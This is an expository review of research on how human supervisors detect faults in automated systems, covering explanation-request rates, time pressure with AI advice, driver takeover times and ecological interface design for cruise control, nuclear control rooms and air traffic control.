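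These figures probably understate how long a worried supervisor would spend. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. In general, they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A supervisor who asks why a vehicle is braking already suspects a mistake and has more reason to read the answer. The median also includes people who received no explanation. Final choices took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 1.9 times as long with colored highlighting. All three formats carried the same information, so a designer can reduce reading time by changing only the format.

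More reading time doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Spillner and colleagues' participants were right in 75 percent of the cases they decided within two seconds and in 67 percent of those that took more than 20, perhaps because they spent longer on the hard ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people responded most slowly when a language model's explanation was extremely persuasive, without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers started timing only after the full text had appeared word by word, so the times exclude the wait for the answer, which a supervisor would also face.

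People can act on very short messages much faster. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a brief cue indicated which color of coin to collect. Players took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the cue. That is probably close to the minimum for a message whose meaning people already know. An unfamiliar fault would take longer to explain.

### Decisions under time pressure

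In the six-vehicle example, any intervention that comes in time counts as a success, even if it is the wrong one. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured both speed and accuracy in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by matching symptoms to a set of rules. Some saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation at the start of each puzzle. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent.

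Some participants also saw two timers, one counting down the whole session and the other a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The last column of the table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer wasn't the best one.

| Condition | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
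| No timers, advice after own answer | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice first | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Timers, advice after own answer | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

Without timers, the timing of the advice made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster. They followed bad advice more often, but their overall accuracy was about the same because the advice was usually good. People who had timers and no advice took 44 seconds and scored only 0.51.

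This experiment doesn't compare push with pull, because nobody had to request the advice. But a continuous display can similarly show an agent's reasons to a supervisor who hasn't yet formed an opinion, while a supervisor who asks a question has usually noticed something first. When the agent is at fault, its reasons may be wrong, so how often people follow bad advice matters more than average accuracy.

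With timers, people resisted bad advice 41 percent of the time if they saw it first and 56 percent of the time if they saw it after answering. If those rates applied to the six vehicles, people using the display would intervene in time, without adopting the agent's mistake, in roughly 90 percent × 0.41, or 37 percent, of cases. With requests, they would do so in roughly 60 percent × 0.56, or 34 percent. Alien medicine is very different from vehicle supervision, and a person who rejects bad advice may still do the wrong thing. Even so, a faster route to an agent's reasoning could lose much of its advantage if people accept the reasoning too readily.

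Time pressure also had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked under pressure, they stayed fast after the timers disappeared. An operator who has just dealt with an emergency might hurry through the next fault, even if there is plenty of time.

### What driver takeovers add

Researchers have measured response times most extensively in automated driving, where a driver has to take control when the car meets a situation it can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that measured the time between an alert or a critical event on the road and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

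The operator in the example needs 13 seconds even with the display. The driver is quicker partly because they have only one car, sit at its controls and don't have to read an explanation. A quick takeover may also be a bad one, since some studies found severe braking or steering when drivers had little time.

Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time, by an average of 1.35 seconds in experiments that compared short and long time limits. In one study with a 60-second countdown, drivers waited almost 20 seconds before taking over. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they feel they need to, since drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seats first. The fixed step times in the six-vehicle example are therefore a simplification. If a designer lengthens the window by ten seconds, operators may use some of that time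 to check more carefully.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, on average. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. Most of the experiments tested each driver more than once, so they probably underestimate how long a supervisor would take to respond to a first fault after months of smooth operation.

Average takeover times are a poor guide to how much warning people need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) notes that a minority of drivers take far longer than the mean. It lists experiments in which researchers recommended 5 to 15 seconds of warning, although mean takeover times were mostly between 2 and 4 seconds. The paper uses the term "takeover buffer" for the time left after a driver responds.

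Slow responses matter most when an alert comes at a fixed time before a deadline. If the alert gives ten seconds, a driver who needs two seconds is no safer than one who needs six, but one who needs 11 is too late. For the operator scanning six vehicles, the average response time is more informative, because the time of detection varies. If both response times fall between 10 and 40 seconds, responding five seconds faster than usual raises the chance of being in time by as much as responding five seconds slower lowers it. Zhang and colleagues' averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

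Most of these experiments gave drivers an alert. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* covers failures that come without one, for example when the automation hasn't recognized an object on the road, and the driver has to detect the failure unaided. The operator with six vehicles takes 15 seconds on average to notice a visible fault, longer than the whole 13-second response with the display.

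## How often people ask for explanations offered on request

People who have a "Why?" button often don't press it, unlike the operator in the six-vehicle example who relies on requests and asks about every vehicle that looks odd. Published figures for how often people want or open an explanation range from 7 to 75 percent of occasions, partly because researchers have counted different things.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

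The "Why?" button descends from two typed commands in MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. MYCIN used several hundred if-then rules to work backward from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, to the facts it needed. It prompted the doctor for any fact it could not infer.

A doctor who wondered why the program had asked a question could type WHY instead of answering. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already confirmed. For example, if it had asked whether a bacterium could grow without oxygen, WHY would display a rule that used this fact to narrow down the species, and a second WHY would show that the program needed the species to pick a drug. HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rules that had produced it.

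Doctors using MYCIN were in a good position to ask for explanations. The program had stopped to wait for them, so they were already looking at the screen, and nothing else on it could go wrong while they read.

Designers of later expert systems copied the idea. Southwick, in *Explaining reasoning*, describes general agreement that a system must be able to explain its reasoning to be useful. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, pointed out that people had assumed this since MYCIN without a theory of why users would consult the explanations. They proposed studying how use depends on the user's expertise, the type of explanation, and how far the user agrees with the system.

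### Reasons for consulting an explanation

In *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) combined existing research into the theory that explanations matter to users who perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to do their part of the job. Even then, users won't consult an explanation that takes too much effort to get. Someone following a search robot might ask why it skipped a room (an anomaly), how it usually plans a route (learning), or, before deciding whether to let it through a door, what it detected on the other side (a missing fact).

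The part about effort resembles the value-of-information rule, but the rule uses the probability that something is wrong, while a user can respond only to an anomaly they notice.

Gregor and Benbasat also used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs data, a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. MYCIN's answers were incomplete by this standard because they displayed a rule without the medical knowledge that justified it. Gregor and Benbasat expected fuller explanations to produce more trust and agreement. They advised showing explanations automatically where this is fairly unobtrusive, or putting them behind a hypertext link.

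The theory is based on a review of studies, mostly of knowledge-based systems such as MYCIN. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, examined the part about anomalies more closely by having people think aloud while they used a financial analysis system. People asked for explanations when something in the output seemed anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in how they used them.

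Asking participants to think aloud is a good way to find out why they requested an explanation, but it reveals much less about the times they didn't request one, because people who notice nothing odd have nothing to report.

*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* reports an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals used a system to make a complex judgment. While entering data, they could open "feedforward" explanations of how the pieces of information were related, and novices used these more than experts did. Users were also more likely to follow the system's recommendations when it had an explanation facility, which helps only if the recommendations are right.

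### Stated wishes

In questionnaires, people say they want a lot of explanation. Weber, Hußmann and Eiband (2021), in *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability*, built a scale on which people rate statements such as "The system should justify its decisions and its output" from 1 to 5. Across two surveys of 212 people in total, demand averaged 3.6 for software that people already used and 4.3 for systems that were not yet widely available, such as autonomous driving and predictive policing. Demand did not differ significantly between current AI systems and ordinary software such as email programs.

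Agreeing with such a statement takes no effort, and it doesn't show when the person would want the explanation. A "Why?" button also wouldn't address all of the respondents' concerns. In their free-text answers about AI systems, they raised privacy and data protection 42 times, biased data 29 times, and undetected failures 23 times.

For *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks about the intelligent systems they used in daily life. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7 percent of the entries. In interviews, 21 people tended to expect that viewing an explanation would be more trouble than it was worth.

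These results are compatible, because someone can believe that a search engine should justify its results without wanting a justification for a particular search. Bunt and colleagues also chose systems whose mistakes do little harm, so their 7 percent is a poor guide to how often people would want to question a drone. The figure also measures how often diarists reported wanting an explanation, not how often they opened one.

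### Actual requests

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has counted how often students actually click to ask for an explanation. The group works with a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every value has to obey a set of rules. The program tracks how each student uses it and gives hints, such as pressing the reset button less often.

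*Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam and Conati, 2019) describes a pilot study that added an "explain hint" button. The button opened a form where students chose the kind of explanation they would have liked, but it provided no explanation. Eight students responded to 51 percent of their hints. They chose "why" 21 times, "how" 14 times and no explanation 6 times.

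That 51 percent is hard to interpret. The researchers had told students to look at the feature at least once, which would have raised the rate. But they warned that some students may have ignored later hints because they had already given their opinion or knew that no explanation would come, which would have lowered the rate.

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), the group made the button open real explanations. The researchers showed 30 students how to open them and told the students this was optional. Twenty-four students opened at least one, and on average these 24 opened an explanation for 75 percent of their hints. Counting the other six as zero lowers the average to 60 percent.

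This is far above the figure from the diaries, but novelty may explain some of it. The students who asked did so at their first or second hint, and they received only 2.6 hints on average. That is too few to show whether they would have kept asking for weeks.

Students also varied in how long they looked, from less than a second to 140 seconds per hint, with an average of 38.5 seconds. An operator who read for the average time would use up almost all of the 40-second window in the six-vehicle example. Students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined people are to effortful thinking, looked for longer.

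Three of the six students who never asked for an explanation found the hints clear enough. The other three had no use for the hints, and one of them assumed the explanation would be no better. A supervisor who made the same assumption would make a serious mistake, because a recommendation that seems useless or wrong is a good reason to look at the reasoning behind it.

### Surprise and the wish for a reason

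Robots have more ways to surprise people than a tutoring program does. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 people about a household robot that does something unexpected. In one scenario, a person asks the robot to load the dirty cups into the dishwasher. It walks past the cups and opens the dishwasher first because it can't open the door with its hands full.

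For each scenario, people rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If half of the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77 percent would want one at the next level. People rated explanations most useful when they gave the key circumstances behind the action (4.4 out of 5) and least useful when they named only an action or a general goal (1.5 and 1.6).

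The result fits Gregor and Benbasat's theory, but the evidence is weaker than the multiplier makes it look. People read a description beside a still picture, so they gave up nothing by wanting an explanation. The analysis also appears to treat the 120 responses as independent, although each person gave several, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Turning an explanation down

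Some people have a reason to avoid an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private US lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. The study had 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI system rated one borrower's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could either lend only to the borrower rated safer or override the AI and approve both loans.

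Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see risk scores when given the option, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the scores and less interested in the explanations, especially if they knew that an explanation might involve race and gender. In one version of the study that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants without that incentive. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

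Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. Explanations that revealed a penalty for non-white or female borrowers made people more likely to override the profitable recommendation, so those who stood to profit had a motive to avoid seeing the explanations. A supervisor might have a similar motive if an agent's explanation could oblige them to halt a job they are under pressure to finish.

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was why the AI had rated a loan as high risk. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate.

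The explanation should now have been worth more. People who assumed the borrower had lost a job would probably have accepted the rating whatever the explanation revealed. Once they knew about the certificate, they should have distrusted the rating if it rested on the gap and accepted it if it didn't. But the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose only when the researchers led them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7 percent.

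Supervisors often have private information of this kind. For example, a supervisor who knows that a bridge has closed could use an explanation to check whether a vehicle's route depends on it. If supervisors reason like Chan's participants, knowing about the closure may make them feel less need to ask for an explanation, even though it makes the explanation more useful.

### Do people who don't ask need the answer?

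Low use could mean that people don't need the explanations, or that they need them and don't know it. The first reading is convincing for everyday software, because little depends on any one answer and the diarists had plenty of experience with the systems they wrote about.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024). The researchers recruited students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. In the research group's earlier study, students with a low need for cognition had paid less attention to the explanations, and less conscientious students had learned more with explanations than without them.

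Sixteen of the new students could get an explanation only by clicking a button, and seven did. Of the nine who didn't, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. So even in this small group, not asking didn't always mean that a student had decided against an explanation.

Another 20 students automatically got the first page of the explanation with each hint. They looked at it for an average of 12 seconds per hint, about as long as the students who had opened it themselves (13 seconds). Fourteen of the 20 went on to open further pages, compared with three of the 16 who had to ask. On a test afterward, their scores rose by 70 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 20 percent for the group that had to ask. This difference suggests that students who skip explanations can still need them.

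The difference is surprisingly large, though, and needs to be replicated. In the earlier study, students who opened explanations achieved 49 percent and those who had none available achieved 45 percent, which was not a significant difference. The automatic version also had a prompt urging students who closed the explanation early to keep reading, although most who saw the prompt dismissed it. Students also lost interest over time, and from the fourth showing onward they looked at the first page for five seconds or less.

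Anything students learn during a session can help them on a test at the end, but a supervisor needs the right fact while there is still time to intervene. Bahel and colleagues' results don't show whether automatic explanations would help with that. Spillner and colleagues found that people can also skim an explanation they didn't request and miss what is in it.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), participants used a tool for checking whether an algorithm is fair. How often they clicked on or hovered over its explanations did not correlate with how well they understood the tool, or with how well they thought they understood it. Some people hovered out of curiosity and others out of confusion, but their hovers looked the same in the log. Several of those who hurried through the tutorial were overconfident about what they had understood.

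Such logs don't show whether people ask about the faulty decisions. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them faulty, and its supervisor asks about 70, the same 7 percent as in the diaries. If 60 of those 70 are faulty, the supervisor asks rarely but chooses well. If only 7 are faulty, the request rate is the same, but the supervisor does no better than picking at random and never asks about the other 93 faulty decisions.

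To tell these supervisors apart, researchers have to know which decisions are faulty, which in practice means planting the faults. They also have to know whether an explanation would have helped. To find out, they could show it on a random selection of the occasions when the supervisor didn't ask, then compare how many faults the supervisor catches with and without it. The supervisor should have asked if the extra explanations lead to more catches without harming their other work, and was right not to ask if the explanations make no difference. The selection would have to be small, or people might stop asking because they expected to be shown the explanation anyway.

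Confidence ratings would distinguish supervisors who were unsure but too busy to ask from those who felt sure and were wrong, which the catches can't do. The first group needs requests that take less effort, or fewer vehicles. The second would not have asked however little effort it took. Eye tracking could identify a third group, those who never saw the button.

### Where people ask often

People ask for explanations more often when they need the answer to finish their own part of the job. In Gregor's field experiment, described in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, 41 people used a working system for personal financial planning. They consulted explanations more when they and the system had to solve a problem together. The effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully during a guided practice stage, so a designer who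 wants supervisors to ask questions might have them practice first.

People who used more explanations also solved the problems better. The explanations may have helped, or people who are good at such problems may look things up more.

People are probably also more likely to ask for an explanation when they are already dealing with the system. MYCIN's doctors could type WHY when the program asked them a question, the insolvency novices opened explanations while entering data, and Conati's students clicked when a hint had just interrupted them. Supervisors are in the same position when an agent stops to have a plan approved, but for most of a run the agent requires no input, so they have to interrupt whatever else they are doing to ask.

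## Ecological interfaces that keep the automation's limits in view

A continuous display lets a supervisor see a fault without first thinking to ask about it, but only if the display shows what has gone wrong. The electronic map on the Royal Majesty was always in view, but it didn't show the fault. Ecological interface design is a method for deciding what a continuous display should contain so that people can see faults, including ones the display's designers didn't anticipate.

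The method grew out of safety research at Denmark's Risø laboratory. Researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air accidents, and concluded that operators had made the damaging errors in unfamiliar situations that designers hadn't foreseen. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, point out that designers usually choose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what information each one requires. If a fault isn't on the list, operators may lack the information they need to recognize it.

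### Faults as broken constraints

Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from how the system behaves when it works properly. Its measurements then obey constraints set by physical laws and by the system's design. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints, so a person who can see the constraints can notice a fault without knowing in advance which one to look for.

Suppose water flows into a tank at 10 liters a second and out at 8. The tank should gain 2 liters a second, so if the level stays the same, that water is going somewhere else. None of the three readings looks odd by itself, and an operator with three separate dials has to think of subtracting one flow from the other and comparing the result with the change in level. A display could do this by drawing the expected change in level next to the actual change, so that a leak appears as a gap between two lines. In an earlier paper,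 Vicente and Rasmussen criticized conventional control panels for giving each sensor its own indicator and leaving the operator to combine the readings.

The operator can see that a constraint has broken only if the display includes every variable in that constraint. Without the outflow reading, a leaking tank looks like a tank in balance. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen want the display to include every constraint that matters to the system's goals.

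To keep this manageable, they organize the constraints in an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at several levels. They use five levels for industrial processes. For a tank that supplies warm water, these might be:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying 8 liters a second at 40°C |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Water in, minus water out, equals water gained |
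| Generalized function | Basic functions | Pumping, heating, storing |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | The pump's capacity, the valve's setting |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where the pump and pipes are |

An operator can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how it works. An operator who sees that the water doesn't balance can ignore the heater and go down to the pipes and valves that carry the water. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which chess players, programmers and repair technicians narrowed down problems in a similar way, starting with general functions and ending with details.

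### Seeing, recognizing and reasoning

Vicente and Rasmussen use the hierarchy to decide what the display contains, and Rasmussen's distinction among three kinds of behavior to decide its form. Skill-based behavior is smooth and automatic, like keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behavior, a familiar sign triggers a learned response, as when a driver sees brake lights and slows down. Knowledge-based behavior means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. It is slow and prone to error, but people need it for situations they haven't met before.

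An ecological interface should let people do as much as possible by seeing and recognizing, and support their reasoning when that isn't enough. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment that illustrates why. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer with arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much as the answers by eye, because some of the mistakes were very large.

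Recognition fails when a sign is only usually right. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators judged the amount of cooling water from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This normally worked, but once the water in the cooling system reached boiling conditions, the level no longer indicated the amount, and the operators believed the pressurizer held plenty of water when it held mostly steam. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that each sign on a display should correspond to one constraint of the process. In this case, the display should have shown directly that the pressure had reached the boiling point for that temperature. Operators could then have taken the same actions as an engineer reasoning from first principles, just by reacting to the display.

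### A shape for cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set speed and slows it behind slower traffic. If the car ahead brakes harder than ACC can, the driver has to take over. The first signs are easy to miss because the gap shrinks gradually. Seppelt and Lee (2006) applied ecological interface design to this problem in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*.

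The cruise control in their driving simulator followed the car ahead at a distance of 1.5 seconds and braked at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. A seven-inch screen on the dashboard showed a single yellow shape, which combined three variables:

- Time headway is the gap divided by the driver's own speed. It set the height of the shape's position on the screen, so the shape sank as the car got closer.
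- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The shape grew taller as this time got shorter.
- Closing speed is the driver's own speed minus the speed of the car ahead. The shape grew wider as it increased.

When the driver was catching up to the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape was a triangle pointing down, like a yield sign. When the car ahead was pulling away, it became a trapezoid. A dashed line near the bottom marked a headway of about 1.5 seconds, and two slanting lines marked the limit of the automatic braking.

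The numbers below are invented, but they follow the paper's formulas. The braking column gives the minimum steady braking that would avoid a collision if the car ahead kept its current speed.

| Situation | Gap | Own speed | Speed ahead | Time headway | Time to collision | Braking needed | What the driver sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady following | 37.5 m | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 1.5 s | – | 0 | Small triangle at the dashed line |
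| Car ahead starts to brake | 36 m | 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 1.4 s | 7.2 s | 0.04 g | Larger triangle, slightly lower |
| Car ahead has braked hard | 27 m | 24 m/s | 11 m/s | 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.32 g | Triangle extends past the limit lines |
| Car ahead pulls away | 34 m | 20 m/s | 23 m/s | 1.7 s | – | 0 | Trapezoid above the dashed line |

The triangle is a good choice for a reason that follows from the geometry. If *v* is the closing speed and *d* is the gap, the braking needed is

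*v*² / (2*d*) = ½ × *v* × (*v*/*d*)

The triangle's width represents *v*, and its height represents *v*/*d*, which is one divided by the time to collision. If both dimensions are drawn in proportion to these values, the area is proportional to *v*²/*d*, and so is the braking the car needs. A triangle with twice the area therefore means that the car needs to brake twice as hard, which the driver can see without doing any arithmetic.

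### Results in traffic and in rain

Seppelt and Lee had 24 people drive the simulator, half of them with the display. Each person made four 20-minute drives, two under manual control and two with cruise control they could turn on and off as they liked. They also listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions about them, which took up some of their attention.

In the traffic drive with cruise control, the car ahead braked harder than the system could handle up to 44 times. The mildest failures were barely noticeable. In the most severe, a driver who did nothing for five seconds ended up 0.9 seconds behind the car ahead and 3.5 seconds from hitting it. That was too little time to ask the car for an explanation and read the answer.

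Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often. They braked at a headway of about 1.5 seconds regardless of how severe the failure was, while the others took longer to react to more severe failures. All five collisions involved drivers without the display. The researchers report the difference in collisions as significant (*p* = 0.025), but they used an approximation that is unreliable for so few events. An exact calculation gives about 0.06. The braking results are better evidence because they include many more responses, although each driver contributed several.

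When the cruise control was working normally, drivers used it about two-thirds of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, so the display did not simply scare drivers into switching the system off. The display also didn't seem to distract them. In traffic, drivers with the display answered the restaurant questions in 3.2 seconds on average, and those without it in 4.5 seconds, a difference just short of significance. In rain the difference was similar and significant. Accuracy was about 71 percent in both types of drive.

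Other results were weaker. The researchers classified 163 driver takeovers from the cruise control as safe or unsafe. Drivers with the display and drivers without it each had 49 unsafe takeovers. Those with the display had 38 safe ones and the others had 27, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.17). The difference was clearer for one type of safe takeover, in which drivers in traffic acted before the worst braking began. Drivers with the display made nine of these 11 takeovers.

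In rain, the display did not significantly change how drivers dealt with failures. The rain blocked the radar for up to about five seconds at a time, and the system then sped up as if the road were empty. The shape on the screen faded from yellow to gray as the rain got heavier, and it froze whenever the radar failed. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading had made the freezing harder to notice. Drivers also tended to turn the cruise control off in the rain, so they experienced few failures, and the researchers recorded only 46 brake responses.

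Forty-four failures in 20 minutes is one every 27 seconds, far more often than any real driver would see. Seppelt and Lee think this may have led them to underestimate the display's benefit, because drivers without it would pay less attention if failures were rare. Drivers with the display might also stop looking at it. But its shape moves constantly in ordinary traffic and movement attracts the eye, so it might hold attention better than a mode label that stays the same for hours.

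### Continuous display or warning

The drivers in the comparison group had no display, so the experiment doesn't show that a continuous display is better than a warning. Some designers prefer warnings because they leave drivers free to watch the road until something needs attention.

*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports two simulator experiments with 48 drivers in total. The first compared cruise control that gave separate warnings with cruise control that continuously informed drivers how close it was to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, took over before failures more often and understood the system better. The second compared a visual display, a continuous sound and a combination of the two, and the combination worked best. Seppelt and Lee recommend that cars inform drivers about the automation's behavior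 instead of only alerting them when it fails.

A continuous display can reveal a problem earlier than a warning, but only to a driver who sees it. In the invented example, if the car ahead brakes at 0.9 g, as it did in most of the experiment's failures, it takes 1.6 seconds to slow from 25 to 11 meters per second. The triangle starts to grow at the beginning of that time, while a warning set to the braking limit would sound near the end. That difference is large compared with the average of 2.72 seconds that drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review took to take over. But the screen was 11 degrees below the driver's line of sight, and a sound reaches a driver who is looking at something else. A car could have both, and the finding that continuous information worked better than warnings alone doesn't justify leaving the warnings out.

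### Nuclear control rooms

Cruise control has only a few variables. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested whether the method works for something as large as a power station. Six crews of licensed operators used three sets of displays on a full simulator of their own type of reactor. The first set reproduced the plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and pumps. The second added some graphics and small trend charts to these diagrams. The third, the ecological displays, showed relationships such as the balance of mass and energy.

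The plant's procedures covered the fault in only half of the scenarios. The researchers also split each scenario at the first alarm. Operators had to notice the problem from the displays alone before the alarm, and then deal with it afterwards. An expert awarded points for actions that other experts had listed in advance.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage in only one of these situations, when operators were monitoring the plant before an alarm and the procedures didn't cover the fault. People depend most on a continuous display in this situation, because no alert has arrived and they have no reason to ask a question. After the alarm, the ecological displays made no difference, even when the operators had no procedure to follow. Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help most with unfamiliar faults in general, so the result only partly confirms their prediction.

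Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured the operators' situation awareness in the same research program and found a similar pattern. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but not in scenarios that had procedures.

Because the participants were licensed operators, these results are more relevant to real plants than results from students. But the ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the performance scores came from just six turbine operators. The expert who scored them watched them work and could presumably see which displays they had.

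The ecological displays differed from the older ones in both the information they contained and how they showed it. The same is true of Vicente and Rasmussen's first test, which used a simulation of two water tanks. One interface showed component settings and the variables that operators had to control. The other added information from the higher levels of the abstraction hierarchy. If people do better with the second interface, they may be benefiting from the extra information, the way it is drawn, or both. This doesn't matter much to a designer choosing between whole displays, but it leaves open whether adding a few numbers to an old panel would work as well.

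### Judging a computer's advice in air traffic control

Plant operators and drivers look for faults in a physical process, but an air traffic controller who works with an automated adviser also has to judge whether the advice is sound. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues explored how an ecological display could help when the data behind the advice are wrong.

The solution space diagram shows an air traffic controller the speeds and headings that a selected aircraft could fly. Triangles cover the ones that would bring it too close to another aircraft. If the computer recommends a heading inside a triangle, the controller can see that the heading is unsafe without asking for the computer's reasons.

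The triangles can be in the wrong place. Radar supplies the aircraft positions on the main screen, but the diagram uses positions that the aircraft broadcast, and some studies have found these to be off by as much as 7.5 nautical miles. Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart, so a misplaced triangle can leave an opening that looks safe but leads to a conflict. Controllers can notice the error because the triangle no longer points toward its aircraft on the radar screen, but this is hard to spot when triangles overlap or when the other aircraft is more than about 50 miles away.

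In 2017, the same team reported an experiment with 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology. The participants watched an automated system that occasionally recommended a new course for an aircraft. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and if they did neither, the system carried it out. To make mismatches easier to find, the researchers added links between the two pictures. Clicking on a triangle highlighted its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

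The links also led participants to take control from the automation whether or not the data were faulty. Seeing more of the problem may have made them too ready to intervene, or they may have seen a solution they preferred, since a safe course isn't always the shortest or the one a controller would choose. In a busy control room, unnecessary interventions would take time from other aircraft, so a display that helps people find bad advice might still slow them down overall.

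The links are a form of pull access. The diagram shows the constraints continuously, but a controller who trusts it has no particular reason to check where a triangle comes from.

### Where the method breaks down

The rain drives and the misplaced triangles show how much an ecological display depends on its sensors. In the tank example, an outflow meter that read 2 liters a second too low would produce the same readings as the leak. The operator can see that a constraint has broken but can't tell whether the fault is in the tank or the meter. A second meter further down the pipe would show which. Vicente and Rasmussen also acknowledge that sensors are noisy and models inexact, so even a healthy system never matches its constraints perfectly, and operators have to learn how much mismatch is normal.

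Critics have worried that people will keep trusting a convincing display when the data behind it are bad. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, answer such concerns, and several experiments support their defense. Reising and Sanderson (2004), for example, found that people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display that had a full set of sensors. Burns (2000) found that people detected faults fastest when related information was only loosely combined, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it was closely combined. In most of this research, people controlled a process themselves. A supervisor who only watches an automated system may be less engaged and slower to question the display.

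Some constraints are missing because the designers didn't know about them or had no sensor to measure them. This is a serious problem for a method that aims to reveal unexpected faults. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that the method works only as far as designers understand the system, although they note that calculations can sometimes replace a missing measurement.

An incomplete display can be worse than no display. Vicente and Rasmussen describe experiments in which people estimated the chances of different failures from a diagram that left out some of the causes. People tended to overlook the missing causes, even when the researchers told them to consider causes that weren't in the diagram, and technical experts made the same mistake as beginners. In another study, which used managers' decision problems, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. Vicente and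 Rasmussen use this evidence to argue for complete displays, but it is also a reason to be careful with displays that only look complete.

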